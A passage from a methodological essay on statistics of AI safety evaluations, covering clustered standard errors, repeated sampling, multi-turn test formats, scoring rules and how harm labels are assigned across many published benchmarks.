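SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score of item i in cluster c (1 for a harmful response, 0 for a harmless one), and s̄ is the average over all items. The sum covers every pair of items in the same cluster. Two harmful responses in one cluster both score above the average, so the product of their deviations from it is positive and increases the error. A harmful and a harmless response give a negative product, which reduces the error.

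Suppose 100 prompts form ten clusters of ten, and the system gives ten harmful responses. The ordinary standard error is 3 percentage points, wherever the harmful responses occur. If all ten are in the same cluster, the clustered standard error is 9.5 points, because the test then amounts to ten independent items with one failure.

Miller calculated two standard errors for Anthropic models on tests of ability: an ordinary one, which treats every question as independent, and a clustered one, which allows for related questions. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the ordinary error gives the effective sample size.

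| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less evidence. MGSM contains the same 250 questions in ten languages, and its ratio implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28. Safety datasets translated into several languages have the same structure, though the correlation for refusals may be quite different.

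The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the usual minimum as about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 8% to 12% of the time. HolisticBias, with 26 templates, is also below the minimum. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues considered in simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model had the right coverage at different sample sizes. In that model, each cluster has its own success rate, and the data determine how far those rates spread around the overall one. The model takes more work than Miller's formula, but it is the better choice for a small safety test with a dozen families of prompts.

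### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Several responses to the same prompt also form a cluster. Counting them as independent trials is an error known as pseudoreplication. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt and then calculating the standard error across those averages.

Suppose that 1% of prompts produce a harmful response half the time and the rest never do. The harm rate is then 0.5%, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is about 0.5. Five responses to each of 328 prompts make 1,640 responses, but they estimate the harm rate only about as precisely as 550 responses to different prompts would. An evaluator who can collect 1,640 responses would get a much better estimate by using 1,640 distinct prompts, if enough good ones exist.

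Repeated responses are instead useful for measuring how consistently a system treats a given prompt. In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Larsen sent 876 prompts 20 times each to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 20 runs combined five random seeds with four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A grading model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

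For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then measured how often a smaller number of responses gave the same label as the majority of all of them:

| Responses per prompt | All temperatures together | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The majority comes from 20 responses across all temperatures, or five at a single temperature. Ten responses agreed with the majority of 20 for 97.8% of prompts.

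Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is insufficient for a reliable safety evaluation. This holds for judging an individual prompt, but not necessarily for estimating an overall harm rate. Unusually harmful responses to some prompts tend to offset unusually safe responses to others, so one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate at the tested temperature. Using the majority label from repeated responses can also conceal harm, because a model that complies 9 times and refuses 11 times is labeled as refusing. Larsen's four models are also small by current standards, and some of the variation comes from the grader.

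Extra responses are most informative when a model's answers to the same prompt vary. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Variation also helps anyone who can repeat a request. Across the four models, 454 combinations of a prompt and a model produced at least one compliant response, and Larsen expected the first to take two attempts in the median case.

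### Four flagged prompts out of 328

The unit of analysis can change a published rate several-fold. In 2023, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases where a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, four of which were flagged, but did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. According to the model card, the problem appeared in about half of the responses to one of the four prompts. Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses would wrongly mix two units. The resulting interval, 0.07% to 0.62%, has an upper end only a fifth as high as that of the correct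 interval for prompts.

Ordinary users usually see one response to a request, so a claim about them should be based on the rate per response. The rate per prompt is more relevant for someone willing to try five times. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported the four cases and the 328 prompts but not the repeated sampling, so its readers could not have known there were two rates.

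In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures included how strongly the outcomes were correlated. Developers already have this information when they run a test. Kaur asks them to publish the unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt and an estimate of ρ alongside the counts, so that outsiders can calculate the effective sample size.

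### Benchmark prompts and real requests

Even a large set of independent prompts may be unlike the requests a system receives in use. Kaur argues that all of a system's failures could occur on a kind of request that is almost absent from the dataset but very common in use. Finding no failures on the dataset therefore sets no upper limit on the harm rate in use, unless the evaluator has some reason to think the two sets of requests are alike.

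Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, using the words in the prompts and numerical representations of their meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. By two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. This result fits poorly with Kaur's description of the benchmarks as partly redundant, but combining them clearly wouldn't reproduce ordinary use.

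Adversarial benchmarks should look unusual beside ordinary traffic, because their designers are trying to imitate attackers. Testing how well the designers do this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur doesn't know of one, and considers building it a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Weighting by real-world prevalence

An evaluator making claims about ordinary use can correct part of the mismatch by weighting each harm category by how often it occurs. Yu and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Haiku by multiplying the share of requests it did not refuse in each category by that category's prevalence. They took the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalence figures from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

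| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposure as printed | Exposure recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Two of the printed products do not match their inputs. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. If the two refusal rates (0.194 and 0.152) were swapped, the printed products would be correct but in the wrong rows, and the exposures would be those quoted earlier, 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence. Sexual content has the higher exposure in both cases, by a factor of about six with the printed rates and about ten with the swapped rates. Yu and colleagues also give 1.15% for violence in their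 text, which is wrong with either set of rates.

Weighting can change which problem looks most urgent. In the table, the model refuses violent requests least often, but sexual content makes up about 85% of the combined recomputed exposure. Weighting also changes which prompts matter most for precision. If each category had the same number of prompts, almost all the uncertainty in the weighted total would come from the prompts about sexual content.

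This weighting doesn't account for severity, so a common mild harm can outweigh a rare severe one. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category about as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and that every response that isn't a refusal is harmful.

Testing on real conversations avoids the assumption about refusal rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI drew a uniform sample of text conversations from users who allow such use, had the new GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled these replies automatically. It forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. OpenAI also ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5 and compared it with that model's actual record. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the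 rarer categories. OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

A representative sample has to be very large to contain many failures. At the forecast rate, 10,000 turns would include about one harassment violation, so a developer who wants failures to study still needs deliberately difficult prompts.

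## Single prompts and multi-turn conversations

Some messages are worrying only because of earlier ones. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teenager who admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly spending family money. In the next message, the teenager writes that a livestream starts again tonight and that they want to send more gifts to win back their place on a fan leaderboard. A chatbot that saw only the last message would miss the main reason for concern.

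Multi-turn tests can show how a system behaves as a conversation unfolds, which a single prompt summarising the conversation can't. Their results depend heavily on who writes the earlier turns and how the evaluator combines several replies into one score.

### Four formats

In a single-prompt test, every system receives the same input and the evaluator grades one reply. The format is cheap to run and easy to repeat. It misses anything that depends on the system's earlier replies, such as whether the system keeps refusing when the user asks again.

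With a fixed transcript, every system still receives the same input and writes one reply, so the main extra work is processing the longer text. The evaluator learns how a system behaves at that point in the conversation, but not whether it would have reached that point or what harm it would have done before then.

With scripted user messages, the evaluator sends pre-written messages one at a time and the system answers each. Every system receives the same messages, but the replies differ. The multi-turn part of QH-Bench, Wang and colleagues' dataset of risks to Chinese adolescents, uses this format. It has 100 items with four user messages each, so every model writes 400 replies. Because the user messages are written in advance, they don't respond to those replies. For example, if the system asks how much a teenager has borrowed, the next message will not answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge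 that this can make conversations incoherent. *SimulatorArena* (2025) similarly criticizes pre-written user messages for leading to shallow and unnatural conversations.

A simulated user can answer the question. Its description, instructions and underlying model stay the same for every tested system, but its messages vary. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, has Claude Sonnet 5 play the user with the same settings against every model, for up to six turns per scenario. The evaluator has to pay for a second model and check that it follows its instructions. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a freely improvising simulator could drift away from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. *TurnFlow* therefore uses fixed rules to determine what the user does next, and a language model only to interpret the replies and phrase the messages.

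*Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether a system that has refused a harmless request becomes helpful once the user explains. The user turns are partly scripted and partly simulated. Each has a planned purpose, such as clarifying a harmless intention, and a model words it to fit the conversation so far. The benchmark has 5,970 conversations built from 398 opening questions. In a sample of 425 user turns, a majority of annotators judged 82.1% natural.

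Live conversations also cost more because the system rereads the whole exchange before each reply. Let U be the length of a user message and R the length of a reply, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, gives the total input over n turns as

n(n + 1)/2 × U + n(n − 1)/2 × R

If each message and reply is 100 tokens and every turn resends the full history, a ten-turn conversation uses 10,000 input tokens in total. A fixed transcript that ends at the tenth user message has 1,900.

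| Format | Same for every system | Written by the tested system | Input for ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The whole input | One reply | 100 tokens (one turn) |
| Fixed transcript | The whole input | The last reply | 1,900 tokens |
| Scripted user messages | The user's side | All ten replies | 10,000 tokens |
| Simulated user | The user's description and the simulator | All ten replies | 10,000 tokens, plus about 9,000 for the simulator |

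These figures exclude instructions and grading. Multi-turn conversations require more resources and also yield fewer independent items than the number of replies suggests, because the replies in one conversation form a cluster.

The choice of simulator affects what the result means. ImpactBench had five experts rate how realistically six candidate models played the user. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI companions, instead chose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which produced the highest overall rate of unsafe conversations among the candidates. That choice is sensible for finding failures, but the resulting harm rate is a poor estimate for ordinary users. The simulator's own safety filter also ended some conversations early, and *CompanionSafe* excluded these from its results. If the filter stopped mainly the most harmful conversations, the published rates are too low.

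Evaluators have only limited evidence that simulated users behave like real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that researchers often check whether simulated and real conversations give similar results, but not whether the conversations are alike. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate 40 of their simulated conversations for naturalness, and the average was 4.4 out of 5. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, replacing the model behind the simulator changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%. This suggests that the choice of simulator model has little effect on pass rates, though all three versions of the simulator followed the same rules for what the user should do.

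### Replaying another system's conversation

A fixed transcript can contain replies that the tested system would never have given. For example, the assistant in a transcript may have encouraged an extreme diet before the user asks for a stricter one. A careful system would have objected at the start, but the test makes it continue from another assistant's bad advice. Its reply therefore shows how well it recovers from that mistake, but not how often it would make it. Conversely, a careless system can benefit from a transcript in which another assistant has already refused.

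TurnFlow measures this problem most directly, although it tests general ability and not safety. Its scenarios check whether a model keeps track of changing requirements, for instance by noticing that a beginner's spreadsheet project has become too large for anyone to build in two months. Chen and colleagues compared formats on 200 matched cases. Models passed 32.5% of cases with a fixed transcript, 35.0% with user messages replayed from an earlier conversation, and 36.5% with the live simulated user. The pass rate rose to 43.5% when templates presented the scenario's facts at set turns, probably because the templates stated the facts more clearly.

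The first three averages were close, but individual verdicts were much less stable. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, then had the model that failed continue from the passing model's conversation.

| What the second model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when a model reused its own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
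| The first model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The first model's whole transcript | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

About half or more of the verdicts moved towards the result of the model that had produced the conversation. Changes in the two directions can cancel out, which helps explain why averages can stay close while many verdicts change. The user messages alone produced much of the effect, because the simulator had written them in response to the other model. The controls show that verdicts are stable when a model repeats its own conversation. They do not show how often a fresh conversation with the same model would change the verdict, so some of the movement may come from ordinary variation between conversations.

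*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, March 2026) found a much smaller effect. It also measured general ability, using fixed transcripts of up to eight user turns that end in an instruction from an existing single-turn test. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in the main version. To see how much the source of these replies mattered, Graf and colleagues made a second version with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran both on six variants of one 7-billion-parameter model. A grader compared each final reply with either a GPT-4 answer to the same instruction or the tested model's own single-turn answer. The score was the share of comparisons that the multi-turn reply won.

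No score changed by more than two percentage points, and the ranking against GPT-4 stayed the same. On the other measure, the top two variants scored 44.2% and 42.7% in the main version but swapped places in the weaker one, with 42.7% and 43.0%. Graf and colleagues conclude that weaker earlier replies affect the scores but not usually the rankings. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from only six closely related models. The result also may not apply to safety tests, because every user message in *TURNWISE* makes sense on its own and a model can largely ignore the earlier replies, whereas in TurnFlow and many safety conversations the right answer depends on what came before.

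OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 has the same weakness in principle, because the new model wrote only the final reply in conversations that users had held with an older one. This replay method was still fairly accurate for GPT-5.5, so it may be good enough for estimating average rates in ordinary traffic, where most replies from successive models are probably similar. It is riskier for difficult conversations, in which two systems might diverge at the first turn.

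### Turning several replies into one score

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, includes a three-turn conversation in which the replies scored 10, 6 and 1. Ten is the safest score, and a score of 1 or 2 means the model completely failed to refuse. Four common scoring rules give this conversation very different results.

| Rule | Result | What it measures |
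|---|---|---|
| Last turn | 1 | The response to the final request |
| Any unsafe turn | Unsafe | Whether the whole conversation passed without a failure |
| Average | 5.7 | The safety of a typical reply |
| Time to first failure | Turn 3 | How long the system stayed safe |

Last-turn scoring suits a dataset whose final message is the real test, and it is the only one of these rules available for a fixed transcript. In a live conversation it would miss a system that gave harmful help at the second turn and refused at the third. Averaging can hide a serious failure among harmless replies, as it does here. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, a training method for models that read images and text, reduce this problem by combining the lowest score in the conversation with the average:

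λ × lowest + (1 − λ) × average

With λ at one half, the example would score 3.3 instead of 5.7. Someone still has to decide how much one bad reply should count in the formula.

Time to first failure can mislead because many conversations end without a failure. Suppose system A fails in one conversation out of 100, at the first turn, and system B fails in 50 out of 100, all at the sixth. Among failed conversations, B's first failure comes five turns later than A's, even though B is far less safe. The evaluator should treat conversations without a failure as safe at least through their last turn, and report the share still safe after each turn.

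A grader can also read the whole conversation and give it a single score, as in QH-Bench. Wang and colleagues instruct the grader to follow the order of events, so that it doesn't penalize a reasonable early reply for not accounting for information the user revealed later. The scoring rule must also specify whether a harm label applies to a single turn or to the whole conversation.

### Giving single prompts as many attempts

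Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one harmful reply in ten turns is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

Last-turn scoring and the average harm rate per reply would both give 1%. Any-turn scoring would give 9.6%, even though the conversation has not made the system less safe. A developer who compared this figure with a 1% harm rate on single prompts would wrongly conclude that long conversations weaken the system's safeguards.

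For a fair comparison, the single prompts also need ten attempts. The evaluator can send the same prompt in ten new conversations, or send the ten user messages separately if each makes sense alone, and count the item as a failure if any reply is harmful. Under the same assumption, the failure rate is again 9.6%. If real ten-turn conversations had a harm rate of 15%, they would be about 1.6 times as risky as ten separate attempts, but would appear 15 times as risky if compared with one attempt.

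Some apparent effects of conversation may therefore be only repeated tries, though a conversation also builds up context that separate attempts cannot supply.

The evaluator should run the extra attempts, because the formula often overstates the harm rate. It does so whenever some prompts are riskier than others. For example, if 1% of prompts always produce a harmful reply and the rest never do, ten attempts per prompt give a harm rate of 1%, the same as one attempt, but the formula gives 9.6%.

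### Longer conversations with AI companions

CompanionSafe measured how the harm rate changes with conversation length. Liao and colleagues tested ten models as AI companions while a simulated user pressed for a particular harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. They ran 1,300 settings separately at one, three, five and seven turns and counted a conversation as unsafe if the companion showed the behaviour at any point. On average, 9.80% of conversations were unsafe at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven.

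Liao and colleagues conclude that longer interaction exposes much more risk, which is correct for the chance of at least one failure. The last column below shows what that chance would be over seven independent attempts if each had the model's one-turn failure rate.

| Model | One turn | Seven turns | Seven independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 8.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 17.0% |
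| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 84.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.80% | 28.14% | 43.7% |

Only MiniMax-M3 has a higher rate over seven turns than independent attempts would give. Since the settings surely differ in difficulty, real repeated attempts would give lower rates than those in the last column, perhaps much lower. The results are therefore compatible with conversation having a harmful effect, but repeated tries could also explain most of the increase.

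The timing of the failures doesn't establish that caution declines gradually over a conversation. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 83.58% were still safe after the first reply, but a constant chance of failure at each turn would produce almost exactly the same share. The failures came somewhat earlier than a constant chance would predict, with about 44% occurring after the third turn, compared with an expected 53%. This would be expected if the settings most prone to failure failed early, leaving the harder ones behind.

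The figures also imply that only about 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations were unsafe at the first reply, roughly half the rate in one-turn conversations. The simulated user may have pushed harder when it had only one message. If so, the one-turn test differs from the first turn of the seven-turn test, and even the comparison with independent attempts is rough. Liao and colleagues are still right that a test limited to one reply would miss many failures that companion users could encounter.

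### Whether later turns are also harder

In JMedEthicBench, Liu and colleagues sent 2,345 three-turn conversations to 22 models and had two other models grade every reply. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. The researchers take this as confirmation that multi-turn conversations pose a different kind of threat from single prompts.

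The later turns were also harder by design. The conversations typically begin with a harmless request and end with an explicitly harmful one, so a high score at the first turn mostly shows that the models answered harmless questions safely. Some of the decline would probably remain if the evaluator sent the third message on its own. To separate the effect of the more harmful request from the effect of the conversation, the evaluator would need to test each final request with and without the preceding turns.

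The differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same user messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9.0 at all three turns, while several models specialised for medicine fell below 4.0 by the third. The test can therefore distinguish systems that handle the final requests well from those that handle them badly, but it can't show how much of a low score is due to the final request and how much to the earlier turns.

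### Whether the two kinds of test rank models alike

Wang and colleagues tested 13 older open models on QH-Bench's 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn conversations. The rank correlation between the models' average scores on the two parts was 0.732, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. InternLM2.5-20B was first on single prompts and third on conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

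A developer who chose a model from the single-turn ranking could therefore miss the best one for conversations. But it is less clear that adding turns caused the changes in rank. The correlation is uncertain because there are only 13 models, and its approximate 95% interval is 0.3 to 0.9. Chance error in the scores would also change some ranks, even between two tests of the same ability. Most importantly, the two parts contain different items, and Wang and colleagues say the difference in average scores is not a causal estimate of the effect of adding turns.

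Average scores also don't show which kinds of conversation a model handles badly. QH-Bench has ten items for each of ten ways in which earlier turns can matter, and a negative score means that the model partly or clearly made the risk worse. GLM-4-32B scored best on conversations overall but scored negatively on six of the ten items in which the user builds up a relationship and then appeals to it.

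### Pairs that differ in one turn

Matched items give better evidence about context than two separate collections do. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,032 three-turn dialogues about images, in safe and unsafe versions that share most of their wording. In one half of the design, the first two user messages are the same and the third reveals either a harmless or a harmful purpose. In the other half, the first message reveals the purpose and the next two stay nearly the same. In one pair, the safe version starts with a question about safety precautions and the unsafe version with a stated wish to hurt someone, and both then ask about people and rocks near a cliff edge.

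A system that judged each message separately would treat the later questions in both versions alike, so it would be too permissive in one or too cautious in the other. Liu and colleagues therefore gave 15 models two scores from 1 to 5, one for appropriate caution in unsafe dialogues and one for helpfulness in safe ones.

| Model | Caution, purpose revealed last | Helpfulness, purpose revealed last | Caution, purpose revealed first | Helpfulness, purpose revealed first |
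|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| GPT 4.1 | 2.45 | 3.55 | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |

GPT 5.2 was both more cautious and more helpful when the first message revealed the purpose, which suggests that it used the context well. Qwen3-VL-32B became more cautious but less helpful, as expected if it simply refused more often. If the test had included only unsafe dialogues, both models would have appeared to improve. Of all 15 models, nine were more cautious when the purpose came first and six were less cautious, so stating harmful intent early does not reliably make a model more careful.

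This design shows whether a system uses the conversation, but not whether it performs worse in a conversation than on a single prompt. *TURNWISE* makes that comparison for general ability, because each of its final instructions also exists as a single prompt. Graf and colleagues compared ten models' replies at the end of a conversation with the same models' replies to the instruction alone. For nine of the ten, the grader preferred the single-turn reply more often, and the multi-turn replies' win rates ranged from 34.0% to 53.2%. Repeated tries can't explain this result, because only one reply was graded on each side. A safety dataset could use the same design by storing every final request both with and without its history.

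### Flattening a conversation into one prompt

When the final message depends on earlier ones, an evaluator can put all the user's messages into a single prompt, which is called flattening. The system then gets all the user's information at once and replies only once, with no earlier replies of its own to justify or continue.

Chen and colleagues flattened TurnFlow scenarios into single prompts. A substantial share of the scenarios that models had consistently failed as conversations became consistent passes, while those the models had already passed mostly stayed that way. Task difficulty alone therefore does not explain the failures. In conversation, models often noticed that a project was growing too large but went along with each new request and finally produced a plan for the whole project. They were more likely to object when they saw all the requests at once. Testing only the flattened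 version would therefore overestimate how well these models handle a real conversation.

Flattening a conversation into a list of the user's messages can greatly help or hurt a guard model. Kim trained three guards on either full conversations or these lists, and tested each on 2,037 harmful conversations in the format it was trained on. The table gives recall, the share of these conversations that the guard caught, averaged over three training runs.

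| Guard model | Full conversation | List with hyphens | Numbered list | Layout resembling program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

Flattening reduced the text per conversation by more than 90%, from about 3,000 tokens to between 173 and 288. Kim emphasises the result for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, where recall rose substantially despite the shorter input. But the same guard caught only 33.6% when numbers replaced the hyphens, and recall was lower than with the full conversation in eight of the nine combinations. Evaluators therefore can't assume that results from a flattened dataset apply to the original conversations. The figures also don't measure false alarms, because all the conversations were harmful.

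The lists leave out the assistant's replies, which Kim acknowledges as a limitation. A guard that reads only the user's messages can detect a harmful request, but not whether the assistant refused or helped. Flattening may therefore be acceptable for a filter on incoming messages, but it is unsuitable for measuring how often a system produces harm.

### What developers publish about conversations

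Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. In September 2026, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful single prompts somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, but did about as well in conversations as its predecessor, Mythos 5. A combined score would have hidden this difference. Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 also covers single-turn harmful requests, over-refusal and multi-turn behaviour separately.

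Successive models are harder to compare because each has a different conversation with Anthropic's simulated users and the test sets also change. For Claude Sonnet 5, in June, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats and adversarial behaviour. Such updates keep the tests relevant, but the new scores can be compared with an older model's only if Anthropic also runs that model on the updated tests.

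OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra, also from September, describes tests mainly by the source of the requests. These were difficult requests from real use and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. That context could be a conversation, a long document or a task for an AI agent, so the overview's description doesn't show how much of the improvement applies to conversations.

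Outsiders need to know the number of turns and the scoring rule to interpret any multi-turn harm rate. For example, a developer might report a 5% rate for ten-turn conversations. If this means that 5% of conversations contained a harmful reply, then about 0.5% of replies were harmful, assuming failures are independent. If it means that 5% of replies were harmful, then about 40% of conversations contained at least one harmful reply, under the same assumption.

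## What a harm label records

An "unsafe" label can mean different things in different datasets. Depending on the dataset, annotators may have judged the question, the answer, or the whole exchange. They may also have used different lists of harms and different standards for how serious a harm must be. These choices all affect the harm rate.

### Prompt, response or conversation

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged each question together with its answer. A pair counts as safe only if it creates no risk in any of 14 harm categories. A dangerous question followed by an answer that steers the user away from danger is therefore labelled safe. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled entries but 99,734 different pairs, because several people labelled the same pair.

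Other datasets label whole conversations or agent runs. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) gives each conversation with an AI companion a single label for the companion's behaviour, whether the companion raised a harmful topic or followed the user into it. *ATBench* (2026) labels an AI agent's entire run of actions. It gives each unsafe run separate labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

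A label for a prompt-response pair doesn't show whether the prompt alone was harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues wanted harmful prompts from 30,000 BeaverTails pairs, so they had GPT-4o relabel the prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful. They checked 100 prompts themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 78%.

Labelling prompts and responses separately avoids this problem. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, did so for 1,250 prompts that trained annotators had written about hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the rest, with no system prompt or content filter. The published counts imply these totals:

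| Prompt | Response | Pairs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 364 | An ordinary answer |
| Safe | Harmful | 32 | The model added harmful detail that the user hadn't requested |
| Harmful | Safe | 745 | The model refused or redirected the user |
| Harmful | Harmful | 109 | The response kept at least some of the harm |

Copying each prompt's label to its response would mislabel the response in 777 pairs (62%) and put the share of harmful responses at 68% instead of 11%. A product that checked responses only after flagged prompts would miss 32 of the 141 harmful responses.

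Some of those 32 are debatable. One user only stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and the model explained how it crushed fingers. The annotators rated the response as medium-severity violence, but a history teacher might well disagree. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some responses of this kind in a second test, which used an automatic grader, were accurate historical or educational answers.

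A guard model has to handle all four combinations of safe or harmful prompts with safe or harmful responses. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested guards on 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. LlamaGuard-3 8B correctly classified 87% of the pairs in which both parts were safe, but misclassified over 99% of those with a safe prompt and a harmful response.

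Harmful prompts also made this guard more likely to flag a response, whatever its content. Among pairs with a harmful prompt and a safe response, it wrongly flagged 4% of responses when it was given the prompt and 1% when it wasn't. Tasawong and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, in which the guard judges the response by the prompt. But the prompt also helped the guard detect harmful responses. Among pairs in which both parts were harmful, the guard flagged the prompt but missed the response in 16% of pairs when it judged the response with the prompt, and in 26% when it judged the response alone.

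*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 34,248 samples for training and testing guards, about half of them prompts with responses. Annotators labelled each exchange as a whole, so a refusal could have the same "unsafe" label as a harmful answer. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had to add response labels afterwards. They labelled a response safe if the annotators had judged the whole exchange safe. Otherwise, a jury of three language models voted on the response.

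On two outside test sets, a guard trained with the added labels had response F1 scores of 0.753 and 0.789, compared with 0.511 and 0.521 when trained with only the labels for whole exchanges. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The scores on prompts changed little. Ghosh and colleagues had chosen the jury for its agreement with another guard, WildGuard, and one of the test sets comes from WildGuard's makers, so shared labelling habits may explain part of the gain.

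Prompts in Aegis 2.0 kept the label of the whole exchange, on the reasoning that a prompt that draws out a harmful response should count as unsafe. The dataset therefore can't contain a safe prompt with a harmful response. Under this rule, the sentence about the thumbscrew would be labeled an unsafe prompt.

### People, tools and presumed harm

Labels come from annotators, from automatic tools or from how the items were constructed. Human labels are expensive, so even careful projects limit how many they collect. In the study by Hu and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 571 of 1,250 records. One of them then labelled the other 679 alone, using guidance from the disagreements the two had resolved.

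Automatic labels are cheaper, and copying them between related items reduces the cost further. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of images paired with text, has versions of the same request that hide its intent to different degrees. GPT-4o scored the severity of only two representative versions, and the others inherited those scores. This keeps the labels consistent, since disguising a request doesn't change the harm it could cause. But one wrong score affects every version that inherits it.

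AICompanionBench combines human and machine labels. Six models screened 43,851 conversation snippets from Reddit, and one annotator labelled the 2,123 that remained after screening and cleaning. The annotator then revised these labels while consulting the majority vote of 20 models. Ren and colleagues tested the same 20 models against the final labels, so the models had some influence on the labels used to score them.

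Items can also be harmful by construction, meaning they count as harmful because someone wrote or selected them to be. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) treats all 440 of its prompts this way, so the grader only has to decide whether a response gives substantial help. This saves a labelling step, but if a prompt is harmless, the test records a helpful answer as a failure.

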